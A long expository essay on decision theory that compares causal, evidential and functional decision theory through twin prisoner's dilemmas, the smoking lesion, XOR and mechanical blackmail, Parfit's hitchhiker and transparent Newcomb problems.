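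If any correlation counts, evidential reasoning can extend even to strangers in the past. In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines someone reading about prison camps in the First World War and hoping that the guards were kind. The reader and the guards are all human, with similar genes and perhaps vaguely similar ways of deciding. Carlsmith asks whether this gives the reader a weak reason to be kinder today, as a way of improving the camps. An FDT agent can dismiss the shared genes, but she still has to decide whether "vaguely similar" ways of deciding amount to the same function.

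### Does defection dominate?

A causal decision theorist would still defect, because the agent can't affect the twin's move, which may already have been made. Defecting gets her $1,000 more whether the twin cooperates or defects. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis wrote that two-boxers have no choice about whether they get the million. Likewise, the agent can't choose whether her twin cooperates, only whether to take the extra thousand.

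Pairs of cooperators do end up richer, which causal theorists explain by saying that this is one of the situations that reward irrational people. Schwarz describes it as standard lore in decision theory that an agent can be better off irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone could design a problem to reward any rule. A predictor might pay only those agents who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. Nobody would call alphabetical choice rational on that basis, because the rule does badly almost everywhere else. Calling cooperation irrational in the same way assumes what the causal theorist has to prove, so it can't settle the twin case without an independent argument. Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish rewarding an agent for her method of deciding from rewarding her for what she decides. In the twin case, an agent gains from her twin's cooperation whatever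 theory led them both to cooperate. Whether greater wealth counts in favour of a decision theory is a larger question.

Dominance is supposed to show that an agent should defect against her twin. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she can't apply it until she has decided what to hold fixed. The causal theorist asks her to imagine changing her move while her twin's stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares think this means imagining a different act while holding fixed the behaviour of the function that produces it. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

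Each theory, they argue, has its own version of dominance. If the agent holds her twin's move fixed, defecting dominates. If she instead holds fixed that both moves depend on the same function, changing its output from "defect" to "cooperate" raises her payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000, so cooperating dominates. If dominance were defined by conditional expected utility, whatever EDT recommends would dominate.

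Schwarz objects that this misdescribes CDT. When a causal theorist considers what would happen if an agent took one box, he imagines a scenario in which her decision function outputs "one box". Her act agrees with her function, so the scenario involves nothing impossible. The predictor has made a mistake, as a fallible predictor sometimes does.

This answer works well for Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, but less well for an exact, deterministic twin. If the agent's function outputs "cooperate", then her twin's does too, because it is the same function with the same input. To imagine the agent cooperating while her twin defects, the causal theorist has to suppose that something went wrong in one of the rooms, such as a stray particle moving the agent's hand. That supposition is coherent, but it describes a malfunction, which doesn't help the agent decide what to do. The causal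 theorist may reply that evaluating any unchosen act in a deterministic world requires some small break with what actually happened. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two theories are alike in this respect, since a deterministic agent can really perform only one act and a function has only one output.

Their reply therefore shows that dominance is not an independent argument for defecting. "Defecting is better whatever the twin does" supports defecting only if the agent should hold the twin's move fixed, which proponents of FDT reject. However, the reply doesn't show that holding it fixed is a mistake, and FDT's own version of dominance persuades only those who already accept FDT. Dominance can't settle the dispute without a separate reason either to hold the twin's move fixed or to let it vary with the agent's.

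### Carlsmith's deterministic copy

Carlsmith tries to supply a reason to cooperate by making the twins as alike as possible. The agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it perfectly, put the copy far away, and give both systems exactly the same inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. They are so far apart that even a light signal sent when one system chooses would reach the other only after it had chosen too.

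Carlsmith then argues that the agent can make words appear on its copy's whiteboard by writing them on its own. It could not make the two whiteboards differ, however hard it tried, even for ten million dollars. For the same reason, one cannot cooperate while the other defects. The only possible outcomes are a million dollars each if both cooperate and a thousand each if both defect, so Carlsmith calls defecting "totally crazy".

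Carlsmith supports this with a point about expectations. Suppose a CDT agent is 99% sure that its copy will defect. It calculates $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. But if the agent did cooperate, its copy would have cooperated too, so the agent should not expect to receive $10,000. CDT therefore has the agent compare figures that it knows are wrong as forecasts. A causal theorist will reply that the figures were never meant as forecasts, since they measure what each act would contribute with everything else held fixed. But the theorist still has to explain why an agent should choose by a figure that it would never bet on.

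Carlsmith also argues that being unsure which twin it is gives an agent who cares only about itself no causal reason to cooperate, since defecting causes it to gain $1,000 either way. Some defenders of CDT suggest that a similar uncertainty gives an agent a causal reason to take one box. If the agent might be the simulation inside a predictor's computer, taking one box could cause the predictor to fill the real one.

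In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*, John Leslie (1991) had similarly argued that someone who kills a bird with a stone thereby ensures that a perfect double, in identical surroundings, kills one too. He called this relation "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Can you control the past?* found a gap in the argument. Carlsmith rules out the mixed outcomes because the set-up makes them impossible. But the program is deterministic and its inputs are fixed, so the set-up also makes one of the two matching outcomes impossible. If both systems in fact defect, then "you cooperated" contradicts the set-up. Anything follows from a contradiction, so formal logic allows both "if you had cooperated, your copy would have cooperated" and "if you had cooperated, your copy would still have defected". Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible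 "if" part a counterpossible, and FDT needs some way of deciding which ones to accept.

The objection shows that Carlsmith can't justify ignoring the mixed outcomes merely because they are impossible. He can appeal instead to what the agent knows before it decides. It doesn't yet know which output its program will produce, but it knows that its twin's output will be the same. It can therefore rule out the mixed outcomes while still treating each matching outcome as open. This is a strong reason to compare only the matching outcomes, but not a proof, since a causal theorist can accept everything the agent knows and still deny that such knowledge should guide choice. Another reader proposed that CDT, like Newtonian physics, is sound within a limited domain, and that agents whom others can predict fall outside it. That would preserve CDT for everyday use but concede that it fails in the twin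 case.

Schwarz accepts that people who stay silent do better in Twinky's dilemma, and that by hypothesis their clones make the same choice. But when a commenter pressed him on the case in 2020, he replied that the right question is what Twinky should do, and that she should confess. He also points out that another way to design agents who cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas is to change what they care about. If Twinky minded her clone's prison sentence as much as her own, silence would dominate. Her silence would reduce their combined sentence from ten years to two if the clone stayed silent, and the total would be ten years whatever she did if the clone confessed.

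Anyone designing agents to get on well together could take this advice, and the agents would then cooperate even with partners who are nothing like them. But the advice changes Twinky's goals, and the dispute is about what she should do if she cares only about herself. Schwarz says she should then confess, and his verdict rests on the same causal hypotheticals as the dominance argument. Carlsmith's case makes the verdict harder to believe but doesn't show that it is inconsistent.

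### Twins who differ

Carlsmith thinks an agent should sometimes cooperate even with a copy that is quite different from it. He imagines that the authorities give the agent a blue hat and its copy a red one, and alter the copy's values so that it wants to make paperclips, while the agent wants to build flourishing utopias. He thinks the agent should still cooperate if their choices remain closely enough correlated and mutual cooperation is valuable enough to the agent.

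FDT doesn't reach this verdict so easily. In its equation, the agent's goals are part of the input to the decision function, so a twin with other goals runs the function on a different input. Yudkowsky and Soares face a similar difference in the smoking lesion problem, where an agent's taste for smoking depends on whether she has the lesion. They give the two possible tastes separate nodes in the graph, and intervening on one leaves the other unchanged. By that standard, an FDT agent who knows that her twin wants paperclips should defect.

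She can avoid this result if both twins' decisions pass through a common step. Each might ask, "If we are bound to choose alike, which choice would I prefer?" The utopian and the paperclip-maker both prefer a million dollars to a thousand, so both would answer "cooperate". A graph with a node for that shared step would link their moves. It would also link twins with different payoffs. If the twin's stakes are ten times larger, the agent's threshold remains 0.1%, because it depends only on her own payoffs, but *s*, her confidence that the two calculations share the step that matters, changes. However, FDT's equation doesn't specify whether her graph should include a node for the shared step.

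Small differences in what the twins observe can matter more than differences in their hats. Suppose the agent sees a light, which means her copy has already chosen, and the copy saw no such light. Some people who would otherwise cooperate may now defect because they think the copy's choice is already settled. Carlsmith concludes that the agent should ask whether cooperating after seeing the light is still evidence that the copy cooperated without seeing it.

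The version of FDT that selects policies gives a more definite answer, which is to cooperate even when the light is on. Suppose the agent initially thought she was equally likely to choose first or second, and that both copies follow the same policy. If that policy is to cooperate in either position, she gets $1,000,000. If it is to cooperate unless the light is on, she gets nothing if she goes first and $1,001,000 if she goes second, an average of $500,500. A causal theorist will think it perverse to cooperate when the light is on, because once she sees it, she knows that she is second.

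Yudkowsky and Soares extend the idea to an agent and her future selves. In their example, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to her and takes a few dozen gym visits, but she would pay $1,000 to skip any one of them. A CDT agent may reason that today's visit is neither necessary nor sufficient for the later ones, and stay home every time. An FDT agent recognizes that next week's decision will be the same as today's unless something relevant changes. She goes, because she prefers going every week to never going. The example is somewhat unfair to CDT, because if going today makes it easier to go next week, a CDT agent will count that too.

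### Ten voters

The same issue arises in groups. In one example, ten agents each decide whether to spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is common knowledge that everyone follows CDT, nobody will vote unless the agents are already convinced that the others will. Ten FDT agents all vote, because each recognises that the others reason as she does. If her decision function outputs "vote", all ten vote and she ends up $999,000 better off.

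This case is easier for CDT than the twin dilemma because abstaining doesn't dominate. If the other nine will vote, an agent's own vote causes her to receive the million. A CDT agent should vote whenever she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that all nine others will. If she thinks they decide independently, each needs to be only about 46% likely to vote, since 0.46 to the ninth power is roughly 0.001. Everyone voting and nobody voting are therefore both stable outcomes for CDT agents. CDT gives them no way to choose between the two as a group, but a shared decision function does.

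An FDT agent needs a higher chance that each of the others shares its function here than it does in a pair. Suppose each of the other nine has an independent chance *s* of computing that function, and that those who don't compute it never vote. The million arrives only if all nine compute it, so *s* must exceed about 46% for voting to be worthwhile, compared with 0.1% for a single twin. If even one member abstains, every FDT agent in the group loses $1,000.

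Very few voters in a national election are exact copies of one another. Carlsmith pictures a voter on a causally isolated island who votes in order to raise turnout elsewhere, perhaps after polls there have closed. Under EDT, this makes sense only if her voting for this reason is evidence that more people voted. He relays a warning from the researcher Abram Demski that the more a person's decision depends on unusual decision theory, the less it resembles the decisions of people who have never thought about the subject. Her vote may be good evidence about turnout among other decision theorists, but they are a small part of the electorate.

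## Why refuse to pay when paying would be good news?

EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem and about exact twins, so neither case favours one theory over the other. To show that FDT improves on EDT, proponents of FDT need a problem in which an EDT agent loses by acting on a correlation that an FDT agent would ignore. Critics of EDT traditionally used the smoking lesion for this purpose.

### The smoking lesion

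In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

The numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with smoking replacing taking both boxes and cancer replacing the empty box. An EDT agent therefore calculates the same expected values, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, and abstains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking can't give her the lesion. An FDT agent also smokes. The lesion neither computes nor represents her decision function, so setting the function's output to "smoke" doesn't change the probability that she has the lesion.

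Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" of EDT, discussed earlier for Newcomb's problem, works better here. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke. An agent who notices this urge, or "tickle", already has evidence that she has the lesion. Among people who feel the same urge, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who abstain. Abstaining would therefore give her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT allows her to smoke.

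The tickle defence fails if the agent can't observe her own desires, and Yudkowsky and Soares have to build that ignorance into their model to make an EDT agent abstain. They agree with Eells that this is contrived. They also point out that if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. For the agent's statistics to be accurate, she must live among people who decide differently from her without knowing it. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it, although their abstract lists it among FDT's successes.

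### Cosmic rays

Yudkowsky and Soares think the underlying fault in EDT is that an agent who follows it can't imagine an act without also imagining everything she associates with performing it. They illustrate this with the cosmic ray problem. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns this has happened, she will have to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

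Suppose an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1. If she took the $100, the most likely explanation would be a cosmic ray, and she would end up $900 poorer after the hospital bill. So she takes the $1, and her belief is accurate because she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her. A CDT or FDT agent who heard the same statistic about herself would ignore it and take the $100, which would make the statistic false.

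This happens only if the belief is extreme. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, an EDT agent takes the $100 unless she starts out thinking that her chance of choosing it without a ray is below about nine in a million. An agent who expects to take the $100 will do so, because taking the $1 would then be the sign of a ray. A defender of EDT can fairly say that no sensible person would start with such an extreme belief. But EDT would give someone who did start with it no reason to abandon it, and a good theory of choice should recommend the $100 whatever she predicts about herself.

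### A letter about termites

Soares and Fallenstein looked for a case in which an EDT agent loses money even if its beliefs are sensible and it knows itself well. In their example, which they called evidential blackmail, an artificial agent trades on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and reads the agent's source code, so she can predict its behaviour perfectly. She sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. The message explains all this.

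An agent that follows EDT pays, because it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so she collects $100 million in the 99.6% of cases where nothing was wrong. Before any message arrives, an agent disposed to pay expects to lose $100.2 million, while an agent disposed to refuse expects to lose only $0.6 million.

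Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a house and call it XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of two things holds (an "exclusive or", or XOR): the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. In LessWrong's *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor did not put the termites there and does not offer to remove them.

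Assume that the predictor never errs and that the chance of termites is 1%. When the letter arrives depends on how the owner would respond to it:

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
| Owner who would refuse | No letter; she loses nothing | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000,000 |

An EDT agent holding the letter treats it as evidence. Given the letter, the probability of termites is zero if she pays and one if she refuses. She therefore pays, because she would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing.

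But paying changes when letters come and has no effect on whether termites do. Before any letter arrives, the expected losses are:

Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Suppose the predictor investigates a hundred houses, one of which has termites whether or not the owners would pay. If all the owners follow EDT, he sends 99 letters and collects $99,000. If they all refuse such requests, he sends one letter, to the house with termites, and collects nothing.

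The example works even if the predictor is imperfect. If he is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent who receives a letter has about a 0.01% chance of termites if she pays and a 50% chance if she refuses, so she pays because her expected loss is about $1,102 instead of $500,000. With a 1% risk of termites, she pays whenever she thinks his accuracy is above about 51.3%. Before any letter arrives, an owner who would refuse expects to lose $10,000, however accurate the predictor is, and an owner who would pay expects to lose that plus whatever she sends him.

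Knowing herself better does not help the EDT agent. In the smoking lesion, she learns from noticing the urge everything she would have learned from smoking. Here, the letter links her payment to the state of the house, even if she knows all her beliefs and desires. She will refuse if she is already certain that she will, because EDT cannot then evaluate paying. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat James Joyce's complaint that EDT has not guided the agent if somebody has to work out the best act and convince her that she will choose it.

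Some evidential theorists also require an act to be ratifiable, an idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this doesn't help either, since an EDT agent who knows she is going to pay will still want to pay. They are right if the predictor foresees the payment itself. But if he foresees only her decision, and she might decide to pay and then fail to, the requirement favours refusing. Paying is then not ratifiable, because on the supposition that she has decided to pay, the letter shows that her house is sound, and failing to pay would save her $1,000.

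### Two reasons to refuse

CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but for different reasons. A CDT agent with the letter has some probability *t* that her house has termites, and paying can't cause *t* to change:

Pay: *t* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000 = *t* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Refuse: *t* × $1,000,000

Refusing is better by $1,000 for every value of *t*. If she expects to refuse, she will infer from the letter that she has termites, but this doesn't change the comparison.

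An FDT agent intervenes on what her decision function outputs when she sees the letter. In her graph, that output affects the predictor's forecast, and through it whether he sends the letter, but it doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the output is "pay", the letter comes in the 99% of cases where the house is sound, and her expected loss is $10,990. If it is "refuse", the letter comes in the other 1%, and her expected loss is $10,000. She refuses because that lowers her expected loss by $990.

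Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference by asking each agent what would have happened if she had paid. Suppose both have refused and both have termites. The CDT agent answers that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. But the letter would then be false, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor never errs. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would have foreseen her payment and sent no letter, and that she would have had termites anyway. Her answer is consistent with the problem's assumptions, but it requires her to imagine that she never received the letter she is holding.

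*Cheating Death in Damascus* works through the same problem with slightly different figures, at least in its manuscript version. Levinstein and Soares charge an owner who would pay $1,000 in every case, including those in which she receives no letter. With a 1% risk of termites, their formulas give:

Pay: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

An accurate predictor never sends the letter to an owner who has termites and would pay, so she never makes the payment. Removing that extra $1,000 from the calculation lowers her expected loss by $10 and narrows the gap from $1,000 to $990. Refusing is still better if there is any chance that the house is sound. If termites are certain, being disposed to pay costs the same as being disposed to refuse, although the manuscript's formulas still give refusing a $1,000 advantage. The $1,001,000 loss comes from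 a CDT agent's hypothetical, in which an owner who has termites somehow receives the letter and pays.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, so XOR blackmail is evidence against EDT but gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT. The CDT agent's reasoning is also simpler, because she does not need an account of what depends on her decision function.

### Do payers have anything to regret?

An evidential decision theorist can point out that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. One-boxers use the same argument against two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. An owner who has paid is also glad she did, by EDT's standard, because refusing would have been a sign of termites.

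The refuser can reply that the two groups were never comparable. The predictor writes to payers whose houses are sound and to refusers whose houses are infested, so the refusers were a million dollars worse off before they opened the envelope. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem say much the same about one-boxers, who tend to find more money waiting for them. Proponents of FDT reject that reply there, so they need a reason to accept it here. They can give one by counting everyone the predictor considers, including those who receive no letter. By that count, one-boxers do better than two-boxers, and refusers lose $990 less on average than payers. But an owner who already has the letter may ask why the people without one should matter to her choice.

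Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, offer a case in which EDT's defenders can't use such a comparison to defend it. They want to show that David Lewis was right to charge EDT with managing the news, and they think Newcomb's problem can't show this. FDT also recommends taking one box, and it gives no weight to whether an act would be good news. In their view, XOR blackmail supports the charge, but it relies on an exotic predictor.

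In their case, John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is green with 90% probability if the coin landed heads and red with 90% probability if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. His captors erase his memory after each choice, and he is certain that he will choose the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

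If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that the coin landed tails. If he pays, he must be someone who pays on seeing red, so he may already have paid in the first round and be looking at a light he rigged himself. Red is then weaker evidence of tails, and Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his probability of torture falls to about 86.7%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, as long as the dollar matters little enough to him. Under CDT and FDT, he should not pay, since neither his act nor his decision function affects the coin.

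The 86.7% comes from a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, in an order John doesn't know. Isaacs and Levinstein add this detail because philosophers disagree about how to reason when the same experience may occur twice. On one view, which most philosophers reject, EDT would not imply that John should pay in the original version. With the bright and dim lights, no two of his experiences are exactly alike, and on every major view EDT implies that he should pay.

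John's captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers. This is true even among people who see red at least once, so an evidential decision theorist cannot say that payers do better in that group. Payers just see more red lights. Isaacs and Levinstein compare them to a patient who is glad to learn that she once paid a company to send her false migraine warnings, because that means today's warning is less likely to be true.

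John also differs from the EDT agent who pays to avoid seeing inside Newcomb's opaque box. She pays because she foresees that looking would lead her to make a choice she now considers worse, but John has no later decision to protect.

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, would apply the charge of hiding from the truth more narrowly. As Isaacs and Levinstein report his view, a theory hides from the truth if it recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT does not recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that things are going well. Ahmed's point about the term is fair, but it doesn't give John a better reason to spend his dollar. A defender of EDT could instead adopt the ratifiability requirement, which Isaacs and Levinstein accept would plausibly stop John from paying. They reject the requirement because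 it sometimes rules out every available act.

Like John's case, *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2017) combines EDT with memory loss. Conitzer constructs a set of bets that an EDT agent accepts one by one, although together they guarantee a loss.

### Deciding before the letter comes

An EDT agent can avoid paying if she commits to refusing before any letter arrives. At that point, whether she would pay is no evidence about termites. She gives them a 1% chance either way, so her expected loss is $10,990 if she is someone who pays and $10,000 if she is someone who refuses. She would therefore pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse, although she will wish she were free to pay when the letter comes. The trading agent in Soares and Fallenstein's story would pay up to $99.6 million for such a commitment.

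An evidential theorist can say that a disposition to refuse to pay is rational to acquire beforehand but irrational to act on, as some causal theorists say about taking one box. But then she can't object to CDT on the grounds that two-boxers wish they had been bound to take one box.

An EDT agent might also refuse because she is unsure who she is. Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that if a predictor simulates an agent, the agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. She then reasons from a more impartial standpoint, because she doesn't yet know which one she is.

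Whether she refuses depends on how she handles this uncertainty. Suppose the predictor always shows a simulated letter to a simulated owner, and both the real and the simulated owner care only about the real owner's money. Somebody then sees a letter whether or not there are termites. If she concludes that seeing one is no evidence about termites, she keeps their probability at 1% and refuses, because her expected loss is $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses. But she might give more weight to situations in which more observers see a letter. If she would pay, two observers see one when the house is sound and one does when it is infested. If she would refuse, these numbers are reversed. The probability of termites is then about 0.5% if she pays, for an expected loss of about $6,020, and about 2% if she refuses, for an expected loss of about $19,800, so she pays.

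A more direct remedy is to make EDT updateless. An updateless EDT agent judges each policy by the outcome she would expect given that she follows it, using the beliefs she had before the letter. "Refuse if a letter comes" has an expected loss of $10,000 and "pay if a letter comes" has one of $10,990, so she refuses, even if she hasn't bound herself in advance. For the same reason, she does not pay in John's position, because before the lights the chance of torture is 50% under either policy. She also takes one box and cooperates with an exact twin.

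FDT's refusal to pay in XOR blackmail also depends on its being updateless. Suppose an agent set the output of her decision function to "pay" and then used the letter as evidence within that hypothetical. An owner who would pay receives a letter only if her house is sound, so the agent would conclude that she had no termites. If she set the output to "refuse" and again used the letter as evidence, she would conclude that she had termites. She would therefore pay, as an EDT agent does. Intervening on her decision function leads her to refuse only if she also leaves the letter out of her evidence, as FDT's equation requires.

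FDT and updateless EDT still disagree about correlations unrelated to what anyone observes. The table adds two such cases: the cosmic ray problem for an agent who expects to take the $1, and the prisoner's dilemma in which the organisers pair players by temperament.

| Problem | EDT | Updateless EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Two boxes | One box |
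| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| John and the red light | Pay | Don't pay | Don't pay | Don't pay |
| Cosmic rays | Take $1 | Take $1 | Take $100 | Take $100 |
| Partners paired by temperament | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

In the cosmic ray problem, the agent observes nothing before she chooses, so ignoring observations can't help her. Nor can it help when partners are paired by temperament and the agent doesn't know her own. If she learns that she is cautious, an ordinary EDT agent defects, but an updateless one may keep cooperating. The updateless agent judges policies by her earlier beliefs, under which a policy of cooperating was evidence that her partner was cautious. Being updateless can therefore stop an agent from using the self-knowledge that the tickle defence relies on.

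These two cases leave FDT with some advantage over updateless EDT, but a smaller one than XOR blackmail suggested. One requires the agent to have a very strange belief about itself, and the other a correlation that arises without anybody computing or predicting the agent's decision. Updateless EDT is also attractive because it needs only probabilities, whereas FDT needs a graph of what depends on the agent's decision function.

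Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some proponents of FDT hope for an evidential version, in which an agent would condition on the statement that her decision function returns a certain output and would not need a graph. But she would still have to reason from logically impossible statements, which is the difficulty that led Yudkowsky and Soares to assume a graph.

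## Should an agent refuse blackmail when paying is plainly cheaper?

The homeowner in XOR blackmail gains nothing by paying, because her money has no effect on the termites. In mechanical blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, paying does prevent the damage. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She writes a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. The program sends the agent a letter when it starts, and she can't stop it once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly and doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

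CDT and EDT agents both pay when they get the letter, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she threatens them. Before any threat arrives, either agent would pay up to $1,000 to commit herself to refusing, because the blackmailer would then not threaten her.

An FDT agent refuses, even after she has received the letter. In her graph, her decision function's output on seeing the letter affects the blackmailer's prediction, which determines whether the letter comes. She loses $1,000 if the output is "pay", because the letter comes, and nothing if it is "refuse", because no letter comes.

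A blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never threaten an agent who would refuse to pay, so she would never have to carry out her refusal. The hard cases are those in which the blackmailer can mispredict her response.

### How accurate must the blackmailer be?

Suppose the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and also, by mistake, a fraction *e* of those who would refuse. The expected losses are:

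Pay: $1,000

Refuse: *e* × $1,000,000

An FDT agent refuses only if *e*, the chance that the blackmailer would threaten her anyway, is below 0.1%. In general, she refuses only if *e* multiplied by the damage is less than the price.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the chance of error, *e*, is 0.09%. Someone who would refuse then loses $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. She refuses even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her the full million. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she pays if the chance of error is 0.011%, but this doesn't fit their arithmetic, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They seem to have meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

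This calculation assumes that everyone who would pay gets a threat. If only some of them do, paying costs less on average. With these stakes, FDT recommends refusing only if payers are more than 1,000 times as likely as refusers to receive a threat. An FDT agent therefore pays a blackmailer who sends the same threat to everybody without predicting anything, and also one who predicts well but doesn't care whether his victims pay, because in both cases the ratio is far below 1,000.

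She may also pay because she can't tell what kind of blackmailer she faces. Suppose 499 blackmailers in 500 predict perfectly and threaten only payers, while the remaining one threatens everybody. Always refusing then costs her an average of $2,000 per blackmailer, twice as much as always paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents resist extortion therefore holds only when the blackmailer is accurate enough for the size of the demand. The larger the demand, the less accurate the blackmailer has to be. If the demand is $500,000, an FDT agent refuses as long as *e* is below 50%. A blackmailer who wrongly threatens 5% of refusers can get at most $50,000 from an FDT agent, whereas a CDT agent would pay almost $1,000,000. FDT agents do better than CDT agents here, but their policy gives blackmailers a reason to commit to threatening refusers too.

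### Paying after the rescue

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise, so the agent will be tempted to keep her money once they arrive, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

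Once the agent is in the city, a CDT agent keeps the money, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent keeps it too, since she already knows that she is safe and learning that she had paid would only be bad news. In the desert, both can foresee this, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them behind. If the driver judges honest and dishonest promises equally well, the expected losses are:

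Pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Keep the money: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

An FDT agent pays. With these stakes, she would do so whenever the driver's accuracy was above about 50.03%.

Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in box A behind. The agent sees two full boxes. CDT and EDT agents take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent considers what would follow from each output of her function on seeing two full boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent would take both boxes on finding box B empty, her expected payoffs are:

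Only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She leaves the $1,000 behind, although she can see the million. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which box B would probably have been empty.

Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay but that someone who sees two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is inconsistent, because in both cases the agent receives $1,000,000 only if somebody predicts that she will then give up $1,000. They suggest that people are distracted by the vivid details of the stories, such as death in the desert or the money left on the table. Keeping the driver's money also means betraying someone who saved your life.

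However, the comparison can be used against them. If people favour paying the driver because she deserves it, they are adding a reason the problem leaves out, since the agent is supposed to care only about her own life and money. Someone who sets that reason aside may conclude that the agent should keep the $1,000 in both cases.

### Arguments for giving up the thousand

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for taking only one transparent box, and these also apply to the hitchhiker. The first is about precommitment. CDT and EDT agents who knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes would bind themselves to take only one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. An FDT agent does this without a contract or preparation. She also would not want to switch to CDT after receiving a blackmail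 letter, because she thinks blackmailers would threaten an agent who would switch.

Under CDT, by contrast, agents should stop using CDT in future problems of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares think this disqualifies it as the correct theory of rational choice. The causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this implication but deny that it is a defect. They can reply that only a commitment made before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore needs a further premise, that an act is rational if it would have been rational to commit to it beforehand.

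Their second argument is that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. An EDT agent expects this when she pays not to see inside box B. An FDT agent has no reason to pay, since she takes one box either way. But economists recognise that information can harm someone if others change their behaviour because she has it. The transparent boxes are arguably such a case, because the predictor decides whether to fill box B by forecasting what the agent would do after looking.

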